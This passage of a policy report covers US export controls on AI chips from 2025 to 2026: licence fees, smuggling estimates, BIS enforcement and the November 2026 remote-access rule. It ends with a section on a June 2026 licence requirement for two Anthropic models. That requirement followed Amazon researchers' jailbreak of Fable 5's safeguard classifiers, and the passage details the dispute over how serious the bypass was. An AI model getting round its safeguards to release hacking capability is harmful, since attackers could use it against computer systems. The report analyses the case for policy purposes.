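ECRA provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. The Constitution also forbids taxes or duties on goods "exported from any State". Several former officials told Export Compliance Daily in 2025 that the 15% share broke the statute, and CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* found no precedent for a fee on exports.

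The government's best argument on the H20 was that the chips went to China from Taiwan, so arguably they were not exported from any American state. That argument does not help with the statute, which covers any fee connected with a licence.

The H200 arrangement has a firmer legal basis in one respect, because the President imposed the 25% duty under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him adjust imports that threaten national security. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs he had imposed under a different law, but observed that Section 232 does authorise duties. The government can therefore argue that Nvidia is paying an ordinary import tariff, separate from the licence. A company could avoid the duty by making the chips in the United States, and the duty might also apply to some chips for domestic use.

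The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) considers both sides and does not predict which will win. It notes that the exemptions may cover every chip that stays in the country. If so, the duty falls only on chips that enter for testing on their way to China, and they enter only because BIS requires the test. Routing the chips through the United States to collect a tariff also weakened the government's geographical defence, because the export to China now begins on American territory.

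Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the whole scheme is illegal. She thinks many companies could sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud providers that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and American buyers who have to wait longer for chips. Dong works for an advocacy group that wants somebody to bring the case. Her argument depends on showing that officials would have refused the licences without the payment. Trump's remarks support this, but when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave another reason, saying the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

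The objection to the charge looks strong on the statute alone, but a judge may never hear it, because the companies that pay have little reason to go to court. If they won, the government could stop granting licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in January 2026, but they sued Nvidia, in Delaware, and asked only to see its records.

### Plants in China and data centres in the Gulf

The October 2022 rule also restricted equipment for making advanced chips, which threatened factories in China owned by companies from allied countries. Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC has a plant in Nanjing. BIS first gave the companies one-year permissions. It then made them "validated end users", a published status that let suppliers ship approved equipment to a named site without separate licences. Samsung and SK Hynix received this status in October 2023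 and TSMC received it in 2024, all without an expiry date.

In August and September 2025 BIS announced that the status would end on 31 December. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running but not what they needed to expand or upgrade, and it expected about 1,000 extra applications a year. Just before the deadline it switched to annual licences, and all three companies received them for 2026. After about two years of open-ended permission, the owners of these multibillion-dollar factories now had to reapply every year.

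In the Gulf, officials were deciding who could have chips at all. In April 2024, after months of talks with the Biden administration, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. When Trump visited the region in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates outlined a much larger deal. According to press reports, it would allow the Emirates to import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

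The Commerce Department approved the chips in stages. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. These bargains addressed the risk of diversion more than the revenue shares did. Removing Chinese equipment and reporting on the chips both make diversion harder, though the investment promises did not.

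The Gulf deals also raised a conflict of interest. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that an Emirati state-backed firm had used a digital currency from the Trump family's crypto company for a $2 billion investment, around the time officials were negotiating over the chips. The newspaper found no evidence that either side had offered one deal in exchange for the other.

### The one general rule

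The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have replaced most of this bargaining with a published system. It divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo remained cut off. All other countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and the Gulf states, fell into the second tier and faced limits on their purchases.

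For most second-tier countries, the basic cap was 790 million units of processing performance through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100 chips at about 15,800 units each. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington, and orders of up to about 1,700 chips per buyer each year did not count towards it. A cloud company from the United States or an allied country could also obtain one approval for its data centres worldwide. It then had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in first-tier countries and no more than 7% in any single second-tier country.

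The rule included the first American export control on model weights, which covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted closed models no more capable than the best open ones, which foreign users could already download. The cap on chips and the control on weights supported each other, because a company that cannot buy enough chips to train a frontier model might still have enough to run a copy.

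Oracle criticised the rule, as did Nvidia, which objected to its burden and worldwide reach, and Microsoft, which mainly wanted better treatment for second-tier countries. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the controls and tighten them. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier, although goods move freely between all of them. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the requirements would burden American companies and that dozens of countries resented their second-tier status. Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day to announce deals that the caps would have constrained.

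The rule never took effect, so nobody knows whether the caps would have worked. It was politically weak because every government could see where its country ranked. Private deals can treat countries just as unequally without a published ranking, and they give a president something to offer on each visit.

### Who influenced the decisions

Nvidia reported $640,000 of federal lobbying expenses for 2024 and several times as much for 2025. Even the larger sum was tiny for a company that had just lost $2.5 billion of sales in a few weeks, and Huang's direct access to the President probably helped it far more than lobbying did. Huang met Trump in July 2025, shortly before the government agreed to license the H20; in August, two days before the licences arrived; and on 3 December, five days before the H200 announcement. Nvidia was also on the White House's list of donors to a new ballroom.

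Timing can mislead, however. On 9 April 2025 NPR reported that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where guests paid $1 million each. That same day, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence.

Trade talks with China offer another explanation for the reversal that summer. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in July 2025 that the H20 licences were connected to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the United States had previously rejected Chinese attempts to negotiate on such terms. If Lutnick was right, the Chinese government influenced the decision at least as much as Nvidia did.

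There is better evidence that Nvidia shaped the details. Its general counsel, Timothy Teter, testified on 2 December 2026 about the company's efforts to negotiate export conditions with officials, according to *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026). The Republican chairmen of two House committees said his interview also showed Nvidia helping Chinese companies such as Alibaba negotiate the security conditions for the H200. Officials often need a manufacturer's technical advice, but it is harder to defend a process in which the seller helps a foreign buyer negotiate the safeguards that will apply to that buyer.

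On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, one of those chairmen, used his powers under ECRA to release the licensing records. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals took about six months, CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported, and nearly 580,000 of the chips were H200s. Some were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. That list does not by itself prohibit exports, so the approvals may have been lawful, but they fit poorly with a rule that excludes military users.

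### Dependence, and Beijing's refusal

The administration's main policy argument was that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on them. Nvidia's chips work with its own software, and developers who have written programs for that software are reluctant to switch. If Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they will learn to use Huawei's, and Huawei can spend the revenue on developing better chips. Nvidia made the same argument in its August 2026 report, saying its exclusion from China had helped competitors build larger communities of developers and customers.

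The argument is plausible, but it gives too little weight to timing. A Chinese laboratory can use an H200 as soon as it arrives, while any dependence on American chips takes years to build and lasts only as long as China wants to buy them. The Chinese government was already paying for a domestic chip industry, and Huawei's AI chip sales were growing in 2024, when Chinese companies could still buy H20s without a licence.

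China also resisted importing the chips. In 2025, after members of the US Congress proposed mandatory tracking features for exported chips, Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 had hidden vulnerabilities. In January 2026, as BIS was easing its review of H200 exports, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they would approve imports only in special cases such as university research. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had arrived in China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By August Nvidia had written off $0.4 billion of H200 stock and orders.

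Beijing then began its own case-by-case licensing. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, but had to keep most of their American allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Sales jumped to $2.4 billion for the quarter. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, that is about 96,000 chips, or a sixth of the H200s that BIS had approved. In November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China and left such sales out of its forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

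American controls also exposed Nvidia to a legal complaint in China. Chinese regulators had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of network equipment, on condition that it treat Chinese customers fairly. In September 2025 they made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken this condition by selling China the weaker chips that American rules required.

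## Enforcing chip licences, 2023 to 2026: diversion and remote access

BIS can attach conditions to a chip licence, but it relies mostly on the seller and buyer to tell it where the chips went and who used them. In October 2023 it tightened limits on sales of Nvidia's better chips to China. Chinese customers kept obtaining restricted computing power by other routes, some illegal and others largely lawful until November 2026.

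### Resale, subsidiaries and rented computing

The plainly illegal route is resale, in which a company in a country that can receive the chips buys them, often inside finished servers, and passes them to brokers who ship them to China. The manufacturer may see only an ordinary order from Singapore or Malaysia. The United States can do little about the chips once they arrive, because selling them is not a crime in China.

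A Chinese company can also set up a subsidiary abroad that buys chips and keeps them outside China, while the parent company decides how they are used.

The Chinese company can also rent time on chips in a foreign data centre instead of owning them. BIS left this route open in 2009, when it took the position that remote use is not an export, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Renting is a close substitute for owning because a company that trains a model on rented chips can keep the finished weights after the rental ends.

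### How many chips reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The most detailed estimate, from the research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers chips physically smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. It is in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the computing power of Nvidia's H100 counts as two. The median is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and it exceeds the roughly 580,000 H200s, each about as fast as an H100, that BIS approved for China in 2026.

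Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling to China in two ways. First, it listed allegations from court cases and press reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one handled. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. This gave a median of about 700,000. Epoch then combined the two sets of results.

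Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of it, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose they have found 150,000 H100-equivalents that reached China. The total would be 600,000 if they found a quarter of the smuggled chips, 1.5 million if they found a tenth, and just under 190,000 if they found four-fifths. Epoch treats detection rates as low as 10% as plausible, and nobody can tell from the known cases which rate is right.

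Other estimates overlap with Epoch's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of CNAS's method for estimating the grey market.

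Tracing individual shipments turns up far fewer chips than Epoch estimates. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have held roughly 440 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch's median estimate. Either most smuggling is missing from the records C4ADS used, or the large estimates are much too high. The criminal cases make the first explanation more likely, because prosecutors allege that far larger quantities were smuggled than C4ADS identified.

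### The cases behind the estimates

The table shows the cases that Epoch lists purely as diversion and excludes those in which the same people also resold the chips inside China. Most of the figures come from allegations that no court has tested, and some of the chips may not have reached China.

| Case | Basis for the figure | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | US indictment | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
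| Megaspeed | Press reports | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | Criminal case in Singapore | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Li Ming | Criminal case in Singapore | about 5,600 | about 5,600 |
| Hao Global | US plea deal | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | US criminal case | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | US criminal case | 400 | 126 |

The allegations against Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's full list. If both sets were wrong, only about 30,000 would remain. Epoch allows for this by giving Megaspeed a range that starts at zero.

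Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. US prosecutors allege that people working there sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, and that most of them went on to China through brokers. They say $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone. They also allege that the defendants set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public, but outsiders had no way of knowing this.

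By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into chip smuggling allegedly worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). However, prosecution is slow, and a conviction does not recover smuggled chips.

### What BIS can check

BIS spends about $122 million a year on enforcement and has sought $301 million. The $122 million must cover every dual-use product, from machine tools to chemicals, and is less than a twentieth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case alone. In the mid-2020s, the bureau had roughly 150 criminal investigators and about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad.

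End-use checks are visits by officials to confirm that a buyer exists and still has the goods. BIS completed roughly 1,500 of them worldwide in the 2023 fiscal year, a record at the time. If it devoted a tenth of that number, 150 visits a year, to AI chips and had 300 foreign data centres to check, inspectors would visit each site once every two years on average. If the number of visits rose in line with the budget BIS wants, the interval would fall to about ten months. The 300 sites are an assumption, and the true number changes as companies build.

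A site with 50,000 chips, eight to a server, has 6,250 servers. An inspector has to establish that the servers are real, match the export papers, and will still be there next month. Inspectors also normally need the host government's consent. More funding alone will not solve that problem in China, where the Commerce Ministry decides which visits go ahead.

The Entity List needs fewer staff, because suppliers do most of the enforcement once BIS has published a name. But BIS added nobody to the list between October 2025 and at least mid-June 2026. Philip Luck, a supply-chain researcher at CSIS, said this was the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms*.

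According to Reuters' sources, an interagency committee had approved more than 100 companies for the Entity List in 2025, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. The administration delayed the listings to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). A State Department official had earlier accused DeepSeek of trying to obtain advanced chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. One source said that companies awaiting listing had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026).

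BIS also extended its suspension of the rule on companies at least half owned by listed ones, from November 2026 to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). Until then, a listed company's subsidiary can generally keep buying American goods under its own name unless BIS lists it separately or another control applies. The administration made both decisions to protect a trade truce, so more inspectors would not have changed them.

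### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that press reports have described as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, as part of hardware purchases worth at least $4.6 billion, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The figure of 50,000 chips in Epoch's list comes from this difference. Chips can be missing from a count for innocent reasons, such as being stored before installation, and nobody has publicly proved that these went to China. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion.

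The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to Commerce and the Justice Department. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation and had announced no charges by the start of December 2026.

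BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. In the meantime, the main known barrier to further sales was Nvidia's private list, which bound only Nvidia. BIS added six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand the same day. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not assert that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). One of the companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba denied that Apex had diverted chips and promised to use every legal avenue. BIS had approved H200 sales to Alibaba itself earlier that year.

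The case also raised a question about the agency's independence from the companies it licenses. Unnamed officials told The New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Megaspeed investigators in August 2025 and said he had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) records the allegation and Commerce's reply that it acted "strictly by the book". BIS began issuing Nvidia's H20 licences in August 2025 too. Even if the contact was proper, one official was responsible for both granting Nvidia's licences and investigating one of its largest customers.

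House committees have since questioned Nvidia about its dealings with officials.

### The dispute over foreign subsidiaries

BIS's October 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company that was headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent was. Shipments to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule replaced that provision with a worldwide licence requirement. When BIS gave up enforcing the Diffusion Rule that May, it did not formally restore the old text.

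This left exporters unsure which parts of the earlier policy still applied, which led to an open dispute over subsidiaries in May and June 2026. The strict view was that BIS had given up only the new worldwide requirement, so the test based on a company's headquarters had never lapsed. The looser view was that an exporter could not be violating a provision that the Diffusion Rule had replaced, or a replacement that BIS had publicly promised not to enforce.

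The strict view makes more sense as policy. A subsidiary can let its parent use its chips over a network, so the chips' location is a poor guide to who benefits. But the exporters had a fair legal complaint, because the penalties include prison and the government had created the confusion itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November, describes the headquarters test as already in force. Morrison Foerster calls several of the bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre projects "contestable".

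### The November 2026 rule

The rule is mainly meant to control remote access. It requires a licence for chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other places. A customer counts as being from one of those places if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The threshold for computing power is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far fewer than a company would use to train a frontier model. BIS will decide applications case by case.

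BIS counts linked data centres together if they share resources and work as a unified whole, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster between two buildings. On this wording, a customer could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. Splitting the work this way is awkward for a large training run, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it is less of a problem for running a finished model.

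The control also applies after delivery. If a data centre later takes on Chinese customers and passes the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if that company had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS may have little practical power over chips a foreign company already has, but it can restrict exports of new ones, which most data centres will want.

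BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but its limits may be hard to enforce, since the same chips can be used to recommend videos and train a language model on the same day.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. India, through which C4ADS traced some shipments, is not on the list. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS warned that governments which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

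Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports on the transactions. One argument for the exemption is security, since American courts and investigators can reach an American parent more easily than a start-up in Johor. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals, which have to wait for licences to buy the same chips. The separate control on serving Chinese customers still applies to American companies.

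Another part of the rule concerns factories that make chips for other companies. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, but in 2024 researchers found a TSMC-made component in one of Huawei's AI processors. The order had apparently come through Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of additional due diligence measures for advanced computing integrated circuits* (2025). Under that rule, a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless, for example, BIS has approved the designer or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be one. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer or its parent is in a place to which exporting AI chips requires a licence.

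The November rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS kept the provision that extends American controls worldwide to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Without that provision, BIS would have much less authority over chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but did not write it. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Having other agencies write the rule may have helped to end 18 months of delay. But BIS staff have to answer exporters' questions about the text and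 decide the licences, and they know best which terms firms will struggle to apply.

### Chips that report their location

Some members of Congress want to require location verification for controlled chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip the chips with it and to report signs of diversion. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The legal requirement remains a proposal, and BIS did not make location verification one of the main measures in its November 2026 rule.

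The usual design relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key, which another chip cannot imitate. No signal can travel faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If an answer reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the question, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, because ordinary network delays can make a nearby chip look distant.

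Regular checks of this kind would have helped with a case like Megaspeed's. Officials would not have to wait two years for an inspector to count servers, because a missed check would give them a reason to investigate. It would not prove smuggling, since data centres disconnect chips for repairs and some customers keep their systems off the internet for security. Officials would still have to follow up, but they could send their few inspectors to the sites with the most unexplained missed checks.

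Nvidia has objected to any mandatory feature that would let an outsider disable a chip, and Chinese officials have already used tracking proposals to discourage purchases. A chip can send a signed reply about its location without having a remote off switch, so the engineering objection is weaker than the concern about lost sales. The more serious limitation is that a location check cannot identify the user. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents through an intermediary would pass every location check.

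### What only the seller can find out

Officials need little help from the exporter to check which country a shipment is going to, whether the buyer's name is on the Entity List and how fast the chip is. That makes the five-country requirement comparatively easy to enforce at the first sale, whatever happens to the chips afterwards.

The remote-access control depends on what the exporter knows about its customer's customers. The exemption for recommender systems also depends on what the exporter knows, as does the headquarters test when a Chinese parent owns a company through several layers of shareholders. Under American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a firm deliberately avoids the facts. Prosecutors still have to show what a particular company knew at the time, and they get much of that evidence from the company's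 own files. For example, Commerce needed Nvidia's sales records to investigate Megaspeed.

Sellers are often well placed to notice a problem. According to the Supermicro indictment, the front company could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying. In another case on Epoch's list, a broker calling himself William claimed that a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation. His account is unproven, but manufacturers do visit large customers to install and repair equipment, and they see more sites than BIS does.

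The seller also has a financial reason not to ask awkward questions, because they can lose it the order. A duty to know the customer does not help when the employees who know about the diversion are taking part in it. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the seller's own people organised the diversion, much as Toshiba Machine's managers reportedly approved false export papers in 1981.

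The foundry rule deals with this problem better than the other measures do, because a factory has to show that a chip is harmless before treating it as harmless. BIS could ask the same of companies that sell finished chips. For example, it could presume that a new cloud company placing a very large order is buying for somebody else until the exporter provides evidence of the cloud company's owners, electricity supply and paying customers. Honest start-ups would wait longer for their chips, and BIS would need more licensing staff to read the evidence.

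## June 2026: a licence requirement for two Anthropic models

Since 2022 the Commerce Department had sent private letters to chip makers, whose products are physically shipped. In June 2026 it sent one to Anthropic about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models that customers used over the internet. Anthropic now needed a licence before letting any foreign person use them. It could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

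### From launch to shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to selected companies to find and repair flaws in their own software. It thought the model too dangerous for general release because hackers could use the same ability to break into systems. On 9 June it released two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations and block requests that might help a hacker.

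On Thursday Amazon told the government that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Senior officials met on Friday morning and then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Amodei spoke three times with a group that included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reported that he asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw the models.

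Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The letter required a licence to send the models to "any destination worldwide" or release them to any foreign person, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied until further notice and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. the company had cut off all users' access to the two models, but its older models stayed available.

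### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5, meaning they got it to do something its safeguards should have blocked. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had previously run AI policy at the White House, gave the government's account on X on 13 June. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separated Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was clearly serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and officials then reluctantly imposed the control. A White House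 official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Officials were also baffled that Amodei, who had compared the dangers of his technology to a nuclear bomb, would keep a faulty model on sale.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee on 14 July. According to S&P Global, he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

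Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In its statement of 12 June, it said the demonstration had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. The company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside firms had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic thought no developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, and had said so at the launch. People close to the company said officials had known about the launch and had not objected, and had set a deadline without ever asking for cooperation. One told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the problem (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)).

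On 30 June Anthropic published further test results. Several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and at least eight other models could write the same code. Anthropic accepted that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block this kind of request, but said this was only a precaution because the work was routine for people who defend computer systems.

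Outside specialists mostly agreed with Anthropic about what Amazon had found. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, said the information was "still a long way from dangerous", according to GeekWire. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse its decision (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). Many security specialists use such models in their work and did not want to lose them, but anyone with access to the other models could check their technical point. The government, by contrast, had still given no official explanation on 18 June, according to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*.

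The dispute also depends on what a control is supposed to prevent. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches. A government can ask whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do, in which case a bypass hardly matters if it only unlocks what freely available models can do. Or it can restrict any model with a dangerous capability, even if similar models are available, because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. Mythos was better at hacking than any other public model, and researchers had found one gap in its safeguards in only two days, so officials could reasonably worry that someone would soon find a wider one. That worry would have justified urgent testing, but Amazon's report was weak evidence that a wider gap existed.

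The accounts of the phone calls conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic fixed the problem by training a new classifier, and it announced the result more than two weeks after the calls. Nobody could have done that in 90 minutes, so a demand to fix the model or withdraw it was in practice a demand to withdraw it. Amodei declined to withdraw it immediately, and officials described this as refusing to fix the fault.

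### Suspicions about China and the Pentagon dispute

One person familiar with the decision said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

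The government and Anthropic had already quarrelled on that subject. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. They considered export controls then, but held off after Anthropic cut off the company's access. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's warning may have affected the timing of the letter more than officials' desire to send one. The suspected ties to China also fit the letter's legal basis better than the jailbreak does, since Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere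 would use the models.

Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between this dispute and the export control, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the control. A federal judge later found the Pentagon's measures unlawful, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Her ruling concerned different officials and different powers, so it does not show that the June letter was retaliation, though it helps explain why many people suspected it was.

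### Amazon's part

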